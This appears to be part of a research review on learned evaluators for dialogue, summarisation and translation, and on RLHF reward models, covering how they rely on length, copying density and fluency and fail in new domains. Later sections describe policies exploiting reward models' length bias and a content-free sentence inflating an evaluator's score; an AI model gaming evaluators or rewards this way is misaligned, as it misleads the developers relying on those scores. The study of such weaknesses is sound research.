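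| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 0.52 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 0.68 | 47% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 0.29 | 51% |
| Some words repeated | 2.70 | 0.91 | 38% |
| The conversation repeated back | 3.03 | – | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 0.34 | 87% |

Reversing the words in each reply left ADEM's average score unchanged, but it changed individual scores, raising about as many as it lowered. The correlation between the original and reversed scores was 0.52. It would have been 1 if ADEM ignored word order. In one example, the reply "will it rain tonight?" was identical to the reference and scored 2.22, while "? tonight rain it will" scored 2.7.

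Sai and colleagues blame the scoring formula. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers in the reply vector r̂. Research on similar models had found that the vectors multiplied in such formulas end up close together, which would leave little room for scores to differ. ADEM's reply vectors were rather close, with an average cosine similarity to their mean of 0.59, where 1 would mean that they all point the same way.

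There are two problems with this explanation. Lowe and colleagues did not train the reply vectors on ratings, so the formula can't have pushed those vectors together. The formula also allows a wide range of scores, since doubling M and N would double the difference between any two replies' scores. When Sai and colleagues searched a large collection of tweets for the replies that ADEM scored highest, they found scores that averaged 3.93 and went as high as 4.7. Human raters gave a sample of 250 top-scoring replies an average of 1.9.

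Lowe and colleagues had already offered a simpler reason for the middling scores. Squared error penalizes large mistakes heavily, so a model does best by keeping uncertain predictions near the average. If its scores correlate with the ratings at 0.43, their standard deviation should be only 43% of the ratings' standard deviation, whatever formula the model uses.

Neither account of the narrow range explains why the wrong replies scored higher than the real ones, because squeezing scores together doesn't change their order. Something about "fantastic! how are you?" must raise its ADEM score. Being short and generic isn't enough to explain this, since "I will do" and "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" are too, and both averaged slightly less than the real replies. For the repeated conversation, a likely cause is the term cᵀM r̂. Before training, M makes this term a plain measure of similarity between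 reply and conversation, and some of that effect may remain after training.

The result on scrambled replies probably reflects a gap in the ratings more than any particular shortcut. People wrote three quarters of the replies that ADEM learned from, including the tweets that the retrieval programs picked. Badly scrambled text would have been rare, so ADEM had little chance to learn that word order matters to quality.

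### Summaries and copied text

For summaries, Durmus and colleagues could identify and measure the feature that evaluators relied on. They compared the entailment models FactCC and DAE with density, a simple measure of copying. Density is the average, over all words in the summary, of the length of the copied segment each word belongs to.

If a 20-word summary copies one sentence whole, its density is 20. Changing the tenth word splits the copied text into segments of 9 and 10 words and lowers density to (9 × 9 + 10 × 10)/20, or about 9. Density is the same whether the new word is a harmless synonym or makes the summary false.

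The human ratings came from *SummEval* (2020), which covers summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article, among other qualities. These are the Spearman correlations that Durmus and colleagues found for single summaries:

| Evaluator | With human ratings | With density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
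| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density on its own predicted the ratings about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC.

The gap between the columns somewhat exaggerates the problem. A program can measure density exactly, but human ratings are noisy, and most systems in *SummEval* average close to 5, which leaves little variation to predict. Even a very good evaluator might correlate only moderately with these ratings.

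DAE and FactCC also seem to detect something besides copying. Suppose density correlates with the ratings at about 0.38, as DAE does. If DAE and FactCC were related to the ratings only through density, each one's correlation with the ratings would be roughly its correlation with density times 0.38, which is 0.76 × 0.38 = 0.29 for DAE and 0.59 × 0.38 = 0.22 for FactCC. Their actual correlations with the ratings are higher, at 0.38 and 0.36.

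Copying is also a reasonable sign of faithfulness, because a sentence taken whole from an article rarely contradicts it. In *SummEval*, a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences averaged 4.98 for consistency, while the human-written reference summaries averaged 4.47. Density is spurious in the sense used here because its connection to faithfulness weakens among systems that copy similar amounts.

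### What these evaluators learned from

A shortage of human ratings can't explain FactCC's link with density, since FactCC was trained without any. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), which introduced FactCC, describes how a program generates the training data. The program picks a random sentence from an article and labels it as supported. It also makes altered versions of the sentence. Translating it into another language and back should keep the meaning, while adding a negation or swapping a name, number or pronoun should change it.

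In data like this, an exact copy always has the label "supported", while a swapped name breaks up the copied text and makes the sentence false. Density therefore predicts many of the labels, which may be why FactCC's scores track it. The translated sentences are counterexamples, but they apparently weren't enough to prevent this. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) notes that FactCC fails on summaries that reword the article heavily.

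DAE learned from human annotations, though not from ratings of whole summaries. The annotations came from *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), which also reports experiments with synthetic data, including 50,000 examples from FactCC's collection.

The dialogue evaluator MAUDE learned from corrupted replies and DialogRPT learned from Reddit feedback, so ADEM is the only evaluator from these two papers that was clearly trained on a small set of human ratings.

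### Choosing between systems

Developers often use an evaluator to decide which of two systems is better, so Durmus and colleagues also calculated pairwise accuracy for the 16 systems. They then looked at a smaller group they call abstractive and faithful. These systems had an average human score above 4.5 and a density below 30, which means they did not copy very long passages.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Pairs within the abstractive, faithful group |
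|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| Coverage (share of the summary's words that are in the article) | 57% | 27% |

*SummEval* had already reported a Kendall correlation of 0.65 between density and consistency across systems, which means that density put about 82% of system pairs in the same order as consistency did. It suggested that measures of overlap did well because most of the systems reworded so little.

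Guessing would pick the right winner about half the time, so at 38% to 40% the evaluators got more pairs wrong than right. Across all 16 systems, those that copy more are usually more faithful. But within the group, where the densities are close together, the systems that copied slightly more may have been slightly less faithful. Any evaluator that follows density would then prefer the wrong system.

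Chance could also explain much of the shortfall. Only nine abstractive systems in *SummEval* have an average expert score above 4.5, which gives at most 36 pairs. Their averages run from 4.65 to 4.96, and four are 4.93, 4.94, 4.95 and 4.96. Three experts rated each system's summaries of 100 articles, so a gap of 0.01 is a total of three points over 300 ratings. The experts could easily rank these systems differently on another sample of articles. It would therefore be a mistake to assume the evaluators are reliably wrong and choose whichever system they score lower.

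The safer conclusion is that the evaluators gave no useful help within the group, although their overall accuracy looked good. If all nine systems belong to the group, DAE must have got about 99% of the other 84 pairs right to reach 80% overall. Those pairs include easy ones, such as a system that copies whole sentences against one that often invents facts. The 80% is a poor guide for a developer choosing between two good abstractive systems, which is a harder comparison. Higher accuracy within the group was possible, since an evaluator that the same researchers trained not to rely on density reached 59%.

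### Length and perplexity in dialogue

Durmus and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three sets of rated chatbot replies. The simple features were length and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They calculated perplexity from the reply alone, so neither feature uses what the other speaker said. Besides MAUDE and DialogRPT, they tested USL-H, which scores three aspects of a reply and combines the scores. The table gives each evaluator's correlation with the human ratings and with the two features.

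| Dataset | Evaluator | Human ratings | Perplexity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | DialogRPT | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| PersonaChat | MAUDE | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| PersonaChat | USL-H | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| TopicalChat | DialogRPT | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| TopicalChat | MAUDE | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
| TopicalChat | USL-H | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| DailyDialog | DialogRPT | 0.03 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
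| DailyDialog | MAUDE | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| DailyDialog | USL-H | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity predicted the ratings significantly better than any of the three evaluators did. On PersonaChat, the combination came close to USL-H, the best of them. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H.

In every row, the evaluator correlates at least slightly more strongly with one of the features than with the ratings. Durmus and colleagues conclude from this that the evaluators may rely on length and perplexity. The evidence is fairly good for DialogRPT, whose scores rise with length in all three datasets. It is weaker for USL-H, whose correlation with length is 0.51 on PersonaChat but −0.21 on DailyDialog. An evaluator that simply rewarded long replies would correlate positively with length on both, so USL-H may rely on something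 else that accompanies length in some conversations and not in others.

The researchers also tested whether evaluators could judge if a Wikipedia passage supports a chatbot's reply. The results resembled those for summaries. An entailment model trained on automatically altered evidence correlated with the human judgments at 0.37 and with density at 0.51. Density and coverage both predicted the judgments significantly better than the entailment model did.

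### Newer evaluators

Researchers have since developed many other ways to check summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes several, including SummaC, which applies an entailment model sentence by sentence, and TrueTeacher, which trains a small evaluator on labels from a large language model. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several studies found prompted language models match human judgments best, though these models identify faithful statements much more reliably than unfaithful ones.

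The closest retest of the overlap problem is Ramprasad and Wallace's *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024). They trained a small classifier to predict human judgments of faithfulness from shallow features, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the ratio of the article's length to the summary's. They then sorted new examples by how well this classifier did. All six evaluators they tested did worse on the examples that the classifier got confidently wrong. SummaC had one of the largest drops, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini had one of the smaller ones.

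As with the "hard" subsets of inference datasets, reliance on shallow features may not explain the whole drop. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this reliance more directly by adding an irrelevant sentence from the article to summaries that contained errors, which increases the overlap without correcting anything. Scores from four of the six evaluators rose, often by as much as when a person fixed the errors. Some increase is defensible because the added sentence is true to the article, but it shouldn't count for as much as a correction. QuestEval, one of the two exceptions, hardly responded to corrections either. Only GPT-4o-mini's scores rose consistently after corrections and changed little after irrelevant edits.

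Some trained evaluators also responded to phrases with no content. AlignScore gave 0.33 to a summary about the release date of the PlayStation 4. Adding a sentence that claimed the summary followed from the document raised the score to 0.76. The researchers chose this example because the increase was large, but such phrases still added 0.1 to 0.15 on average to the vulnerable evaluators' scores.

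GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness, similar to the one Lee and colleagues found in answer graders. When Ramprasad and Wallace altered an article to contradict well-known facts, the model sometimes preferred a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the article. This happened in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles.

The retest suggests that the overlap problem persists in newer trained evaluators and is smaller in at least one prompted model. But Ramprasad and Wallace didn't measure density or repeat the ranking of closely matched systems, where FactCC and DAE had done worst. They also didn't test evaluators of chatbot replies, so their results can't show whether newer evaluators' scores still correlate with length and perplexity.

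Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, studied another kind of overlap, between a model's summary and one written by a person. They asked nine fairly small language models to choose the better of the two, each close to 100 words long. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest chose the model's summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one.

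Fang and colleagues call this a bias, but their experiment had no human ratings of which summary was better. Some of the human summaries came from the same news collection as those in *SummEval*, where experts rated the reference summaries 3.26 for coherence and BART's summaries 4.18, so preferring the model's summary could sometimes be correct. It is also unsurprising that judges have weaker preferences between nearly identical summaries.

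*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reported the opposite result. Five language models scored summaries on separate qualities, and the researchers excluded each model's scores for its own summaries. All five gave human summaries higher scores for informativeness and faithfulness, as human raters did, while some models' summaries matched or slightly beat human ones on coherence and conciseness. Differences in the judges, the human summaries or the question the judges answered could each explain why the two studies disagree.

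## How much agreement with humans is lost in a new domain?

Trained evaluators of machine translation agree less with human raters on kinds of text they weren't trained on, but estimates of the drop depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Translation offers the best evidence because researchers have collected expert ratings there specifically to compare domains.

### Why tests on WMT are flattering

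Developers train COMET on WMT ratings, first on the plentiful direct assessments and then on the scarcer MQM ratings.

The yearly WMT tests use new sentences and new systems, but often the same kinds of text, especially news. An evaluator that relies on a regularity in news translations can therefore pass every year, just as the evaluator that used length looked best in its own domain in the two-feature example. After the 2022 test, the WMT organisers called trained evaluators "not only better, but also robust to different domains". Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, questioned that claim and tested it on medical research.

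"Medical" is a loose label that can cover both clinical reports and public health advice. *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) therefore defines a domain by where the text came from rather than by its topic. The thesis also argues that because evaluators depend on scarce human annotations, they are more vulnerable to a change of domain than translation systems are.

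### The biomedical test

Zouhar and colleagues used academic abstracts that 21 systems had translated for the WMT 2021 biomedical task. Forty-six linguists with medical experience marked the errors under MQM rules, producing about 25,000 judgements in 11 language directions. The abstracts had been published in two languages, but non-native speakers or machines might have written some of them, so professional translators produced new references. Other linguists checked these, and a third group corrected them.

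Comparing an evaluator's raw correlation on the two sets would be misleading because the biomedical data has fewer differences in quality to predict. In that data, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data. The researchers therefore measured an evaluator's gain, which is its Kendall correlation with the ratings minus the average correlation of three overlap scores (BLEU, chrF and TER) on the same data.

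For evaluators trained on ratings, such as COMET and BLEURT, the gain was much smaller on biomedical text than on WMT text, and sometimes negative. The gain did not shrink in this way for BERTScore and Prism, which use pretrained networks but no ratings. Two prompted language models also lost much of their gain, but their developers hadn't disclosed the training data, so nobody could tell whether biomedical text was further from that data than WMT text was.

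COMET still correlated better with human ratings on the biomedical text than any other evaluator, though it had lost much of its lead. A developer choosing an evaluator for medical abstracts would have had no reason to go back to BLEU.

### Does training on WMT cause the weakness?

COMET might have started out as a decent judge of medical text and got worse as it adapted to WMT. To check, Zouhar and colleagues retrained it with different numbers of passes over the WMT ratings, using three language pairs. These are some of the resulting Kendall correlations:

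| Passes over direct assessments | Passes over MQM ratings | WMT test | Biomedical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.285 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.323 | 0.270 |

The biomedical correlation rises quickly and then hardly moves. The researchers conclude that COMET is a weak judge of biomedical text at every stage, rather than learning the skill and then forgetting it.

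In the table, a single pass over WMT's direct assessments raises COMET's correlation by 0.21 on both tests, so what it learned from WMT helped about as much on medical abstracts as on WMT's own data. The evidence for a drop comes mainly from the overlap scores, which did better on the biomedical data than on WMT's. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) also found that training Prism on human judgements made it more accurate on single segments in an unseen test set that covered several language pairs and domains.

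Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training data further raised its correlation on biomedical text, from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Nearly two thirds of the improvement came from the first 1,000 ratings. Ignoring ties, this means that COMET ordered about 64% of pairs correctly without the biomedical ratings and 66% with all 6,000.

This shows that COMET's design can handle biomedical text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the domain. The researchers held out whole documents from training, but apparently not raters or systems, and each language pair had only two to four raters. So COMET may have learned some of those raters' habits, as the Specialist did, or which systems tended to score well.

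### The same raters and systems in three domains

Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, designed their study to rule out such differences. For each language pair, they kept the same pool of raters and the same six translation systems across three kinds of English text:

- news from WMT's 2023 test
- medical documents from the European Medicines Agency
- log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants, which are full of abbreviations and clipped phrases.

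The systems translated these into German, Chinese and Korean, and the raters produced 18,800 annotations under the ESA protocol. Professional translators rated the Chinese and Korean translations. Students with annotation experience rated the German translations, with four raters for each news or medical translation and two for each log entry.

None of the evaluators used a reference translation. XCOMET, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi were trained on ratings in the usual way, and the researchers averaged their results. Remedy was trained on preferences between translations, and GEMBA is a prompt, used here with GPT-4o. The researchers compared the evaluators with how well the raters agreed with each other, rather than with BLEU.

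On single segments, the evaluators seemed robust. Agreement was measured by pairwise accuracy with ties, which is how often an evaluator and a rater agree on which of two translations of the same sentence is better, or that neither is. For English–Chinese, the three trained evaluators averaged 0.60 on news and 0.62 on the chemical logs, while Remedy's accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.69. On English–German news, Remedy agreed with the raters more often (0.58) than the raters agreed with each other (0.55).

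The results for whole systems were different. Here the researchers used soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how clear each preference is. For every pair of systems, the same statistical test is run on the raters' scores and on the evaluator's scores, giving two p-values. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between them. If the raters' scores clearly favour one system (p = 0.02) and the evaluator's scores favour it less clearly (p = 0.30), the pair scores 0.72.

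On news, the evaluators reached about 0.85 to 0.91 on this measure, close to the raters' agreement with each other. On the chemical logs, Schmidt and colleagues' headline result is 0.78 to 0.83 for the evaluators and 0.96 for the raters, though their fuller results for evaluators go up to 0.87. These figures are based on averages over each system's translations, so 0.96 doesn't mean that two people agree about a single sentence 96% of the time.

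The gap looks larger than the evaluators' own decline because the raters also agreed unusually well on the logs. The log set had more source texts than the news set (652 compared with 249) and more errors per translation. Both differences make it easier to tell systems apart, but the evaluators didn't benefit from them.

Six systems also make only 15 pairs. Confidently ranking one pair the wrong way round lowers agreement by 1/15, or about 0.07, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.96 is a little over two pairs. The evaluators fell behind the raters in all three languages, which makes the result less fragile than if it came from only one.

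### How noisy ratings can hide a drop

A rating reflects both the quality of a translation and accidents such as a missed error. Suppose a share k of the variation in one rater's scores comes from quality and the rest is random. Two such raters will correlate at k. An evaluator whose correlation with true quality is c will correlate with one rater at only

c × √k

With some invented numbers, this can hide a large drop:

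| | News | Chemical logs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's correlation with true quality | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Evaluator's correlation with one rater | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Evaluator's correlation with the average of four raters | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The evaluator is much worse on the logs, but the logs' ratings are less noisy, so with one rater per translation it appears to do equally well in both domains. Averaging four ratings per translation removes some of the noise and reveals part of the drop.

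Noise in the ratings can also make agreement appear to drop when it hasn't. If the evaluator's true correlation with human judgment were 0.80 in both domains, but raters correlated with each other at 0.60 on news and only 0.40 on the logs, the evaluator's correlation with a single rater would fall from 0.62 to 0.51.

Schmidt and colleagues found the hidden kind of drop when they compared evaluators against the average of four German ratings instead of a single rating. The evaluators' accuracy on individual segments rose from 0.54 to 0.60 on news but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on medical documents. Averaging improved the raters' agreement with each other by about the same amount in both domains (0.11 and 0.10), so the difference in rating noise between them was small.

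Only two people had rated each chemical log entry, so the researchers instead reduced noise by averaging scores over groups of segments translated by the same system. With single segments, the best evaluator's agreement with the raters was about 0.04 lower than the raters' agreement with each other. As the groups grew, the raters' agreement with each other approached 1.0, but the evaluators' agreement with them levelled off at around 0.8. On news, the evaluators did about as well as the raters at every group size.

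Grouping also helped separate good evaluators from bad ones. On single segments, GEMBA did no better than a baseline that didn't use the source text and so couldn't check a translation's meaning. With groups of six, GEMBA was ahead by about 0.08.

### Errors that don't average out

The plateau at 0.8 suggests consistent mistakes, because random ones would cancel out in a large group. Different evaluators seem to share some of these mistakes, since averaging the scores of four evaluators barely improved their agreement with the raters.

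One such mistake is overrating particular systems. The table gives the English–German scores for medical documents. Each column has its own scale, with 0 as the average, so the order and spacing of the systems matter more than the exact numbers. The researchers split the four raters into two pairs.

| System | Raters, pair A | Raters, pair B | Trained evaluators | Remedy | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
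| Azure | 0.76 | 1.41 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.32 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DeepL | 0.41 | 0.41 | −1.20 | −0.67 | 0.98 |
| Tower | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.94 | −1.62 | −0.86 |
| X-ALMA | −1.55 | −1.55 | 0.34 | 0.59 | −1.51 |

Both pairs of raters ranked X-ALMA, an open-source system, clearly last. The trained evaluators ranked it third and DeepL last, while Remedy ranked X-ALMA second. On news, the trained evaluators had correctly ranked DeepL above X-ALMA. GEMBA ranked these two systems correctly on medical documents, but on the chemical logs it ranked X-ALMA above Azure, as the other evaluators did, while both raters ranked Azure higher.

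Schmidt and colleagues found no such preference in Chinese or Korean. They suggest that X-ALMA and the evaluators may share training data, or that X-ALMA's training may have rewarded the kind of translations these evaluators score highly. They consider both more likely in German, where more ratings exist. If so, the evaluators' error has as much to do with the translation system as with the domain.

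The trained evaluators also underrated the translations of the chemical logs, scoring them 0.37 standard deviations lower than the raters did after the researchers put all scores on a common scale. Remedy overrated the logs by 0.30 to 0.48 and underrated the medical documents by 0.28 to 0.39. GEMBA's scores were within about 0.15 of the raters' scores.

XCOMET's error marks show this pessimism. On the logs, it marked 80% of the text that raters had marked as wrong, up from 46% on news. But raters had marked only 23% of the text that it marked. In one translation of "Grease line is interrupted near the front end", it marked many of the words, while the raters had marked only two.

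If an evaluator scores every system too low by the same amount, the ranking of the systems doesn't change. But a company that has people check every translation scoring below a fixed cut-off would pay them to check many good ones.

Schmidt and colleagues recommend prompted judges for comparisons across domains, but in the biomedical study prompted evaluators lost much of their lead. The two studies used different judges, languages and measures. In the newer study, GEMBA's advantage is clearer for average scores and medical documents than for ranking systems on the logs. It is too early to treat prompted judges as safe to use in any new domain.

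### Objections to the biomedical result

Schmidt and colleagues also reanalysed part of the biomedical data and raised two objections. The first is label imbalance. So many translations had no marked errors that two translations of the same sentence often tied, and plain Kendall correlation doesn't credit an evaluator for predicting ties. With a measure that does, no evaluator consistently beat always answering "tie" on Chinese–English. Grouping segments brought most evaluators above chance again, so the near-random results came largely from the data.

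The other objection is that the biomedical study assumed overlap scores such as BLEU work equally well in every domain. On English–Russian biomedical text, BLEU beat the constant answer by nearly 20 points, but on WMT news it was only slightly better. Schmidt and colleagues think medical abstracts suit BLEU because they are more literal and formulaic. COMET's lead over BLEU can therefore shrink on biomedical text even if COMET judges both domains equally well.

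The carefully checked biomedical references may also have reduced COMET's lead. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared language pairs with good and poor references. System-level agreement was about 0.15 lower with poor references for BLEU, chrF and BERTScore, but only 0.04 lower for COMET. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* also found that training on ratings makes evaluators more robust to machine-translated references. If the biomedical references were better than WMT's, they would have helped BLEU, chrF and BERTScore more than COMET, and COMET's lead would have shrunk for that reason alone. Nobody has tested this explanation on the biomedical data.

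These objections make the size of the biomedical drop uncertain. They don't affect COMET's improvement from biomedical ratings, and they don't apply to the newer study, which used no references and didn't use BLEU as its baseline.

### WMT's own tests in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, WMT's test also became less like the evaluators' training data. The organisers picked source texts that were hard to translate, used longer passages and covered 16 language pairs, many of them new. The table gives some of Lavie and colleagues' averages for the 14 pairs with reference translations. Like Schmidt's team, they measured agreement using pairwise accuracy with ties for segments and soft pairwise accuracy for systems.

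| Evaluator | Type | Segments | All systems | Systems probably not tuned to evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to reference, not trained on ratings | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | Overlap with reference | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
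| Sentinel | Trained on ratings, sees only the translation | 0.494 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| CometKiwi | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.551 |

In recent years, trained evaluators had done best, but this time the simple metric chrF beat both COMET-22 and MetricX-25. CometKiwi did worse than the sentinel, which cannot measure whether a translation matches its source.

The last column shows that part of this wasn't a domain effect. Some developers train their translation systems to score well on COMET and similar evaluators, which then overrate those systems. Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison with systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mainly general language models and public translation services. The gap between COMET-22 and chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, but GPT-4.1 was still 0.07 ahead of COMET-22.

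The organisers can't fully explain the rest. They suggest possible reasons, including harder texts, longer passages, fewer segments per language and a wider range of quality. The scores for single segments are also close together, with only 0.064 between YiSi-1 and the sentinel, so small differences there may mean little.

One cause that is easier to see is output in the wrong language or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Human raters gave such output almost no points. One rater scored some of the Serbian translations below 10 out of 100. A second rater identified these with an F1 of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 42% for COMET-22, even with the best cut-off for each. If the older WMT ratings contained few failures of this kind, COMET-22 had little chance to learn how severely people judge them.

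The 2026 task continues the 2025 one and, according to WMT (2026), focuses on judging translations in context. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the findings under the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", which suggests that small models did well. The subtitle doesn't show whether those models were trained on ratings or how they did on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### What a drop proves

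An evaluator's agreement with people can drop in a new domain even if the evaluator doesn't rely on any spurious correlate. The biomedical and cross-domain studies each rule out some of the other explanations for such a drop.

Noisier ratings are one possible explanation for the lost agreement. The biomedical study can't rule this out, because different people rated its two sets and few biomedical segments had ratings from more than one person. The cross-domain study largely can, since its raters agreed with each other better on the chemical logs than on news. They could still have agreed on wrong judgments, because the German raters were students, and two people who don't know chemical-plant jargon may accept the same wrong term. The Chinese and Korean raters were professionals, which makes this less of a worry, but they weren't necessarily chemists either.

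Testing on different systems could also lower agreement, as it could have when ADEM scored replies from systems missing from its training data. Only the cross-domain study kept the systems the same.

The biomedical study gives fairly good evidence that COMET didn't lose agreement simply because its pretrained network had seen too little medical vocabulary. BERTScore uses the same network, and Zouhar and colleagues trained that network further on medical text. BERTScore improved, but COMET didn't. If unfamiliar medical words had been the problem, both should have improved. COMET might still have failed to learn which mistakes in medical terms matter, since that requires ratings as well as text.

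The vocabulary of the abstracts wasn't unusually different from WMT's either. The researchers measured overlap as the number of words two domains share divided by the size of the smaller vocabulary. News had an overlap of 0.36 with the biomedical texts and 0.35 with online shopping, which was already part of WMT's 2022 test. The cross-domain study has no comparable check, so the abbreviations in the chemical logs could explain some of its drop in agreement.

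Neither study rules out a difference in error types as an explanation for the lost agreement. In the WMT data, 47% of errors concerned fluency and 44% accuracy, whereas in the biomedical data the shares were 66% and 18%. An evaluator that detected 80% of accuracy errors and 40% of fluency errors in both domains would catch 54% of all errors in the WMT data but 41% in the biomedical data, counting only these two types. Major errors made up 58% of all errors in the chemical logs, compared with 27% in news.

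The remaining explanation is a spurious correlate. Closeness to the source was a plausible one for translations of film jokes, and fluency is the best candidate for the chemical logs. Good news translations read smoothly, but a faithful translation of a clipped log entry is also clipped, so an evaluator that rewards smooth prose will mark it down. Schmidt and colleagues found some support for this, because the amount by which the trained evaluators underrated translations closely followed that of a baseline given only the translation.

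This evidence is indirect. The baseline may respond to any feature that distinguishes a text from WMT's, including jargon, and Remedy overrated the same logs. The researchers also found that XCOMET's internal representations grouped translations by domain more than by quality, but a model can represent a text's domain without using it to calculate the score. Fluency would meet the formal definition of a spurious correlate only if the scores still followed it where the human ratings didn't. Showing this would require measuring fluency separately, which neither study did.

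## Do reward models and language-model judges have the same problem?

Reward models have the same problem because they are learned evaluators fitted to human choices. Their errors also do more damage than a metric's, since developers train a language model to write whatever the reward model scores highly. Prompted language-model judges share some of the same biases, such as favoring longer answers, but these need a different explanation because the judges are not fitted to a small set of ratings.

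### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Written in terms of Δ, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Training minimises the average of −ln P over the pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the response people preferred. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human preferences. If a reward model could detect only which answer was longer, the best fit to these comparisons would give the longer answer a 0.557 probability of winning, which requires scoring it ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 higher.

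A bonus of 0.23 for some feature may do no harm in a metric. If two chatbots use the feature equally often, the bonus adds the same amount to both averages. But in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. The optimal model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 8% of the original responses have the feature, and rewards differ only by the bonus for it. With β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of the feature by about 10, which raises its share to 46%. With β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, its share rises to 96%. Real training often stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a preference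 of 56 to 44 can put a feature in most of the model's responses.

Optimisation also moves the text away from anything the raters saw. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarisation model this way, their reward models' scores for its summaries agreed less and less as training went on. Optimising against a reward model causes the same kind of domain shift that occurs when someone gives a translation evaluator a new kind of text.

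### The early length studies

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks, then sorted its responses from before and after RLHF into groups of similar length. Any rise in reward within a group could not be due to length. They attributed the rest of the overall improvement to the shift towards longer responses.

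| Dataset and source of preferences | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human choices | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 98% |
| Stack, upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 47% |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 73% |

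The data favoured longer responses only mildly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. The preference was weakest in WebGPT, yet the correlation was strongest for its reward model. That model was also the least accurate, at 61.5% on held-out pairs, so it may have learned little besides length. All three reward models gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in most of their training pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer response.

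The 98% figure is imprecise because few WebGPT responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a larger β, which kept the lengths closer together, length still accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD. The figure for Stack may be low because its responses were near the length limit from the start.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Prompted language-model judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favored length too, but on WebGPT and RLCD, training for length must also have changed something else they favored. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer text on those two tasks but won only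 48% and 52% of comparisons.

Features other than length also grew. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, and roughly 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. A summarisation model trained on human preferences doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages, while one trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Combining five reward models with different pretraining did not prevent these changes, because all five made similar mistakes.

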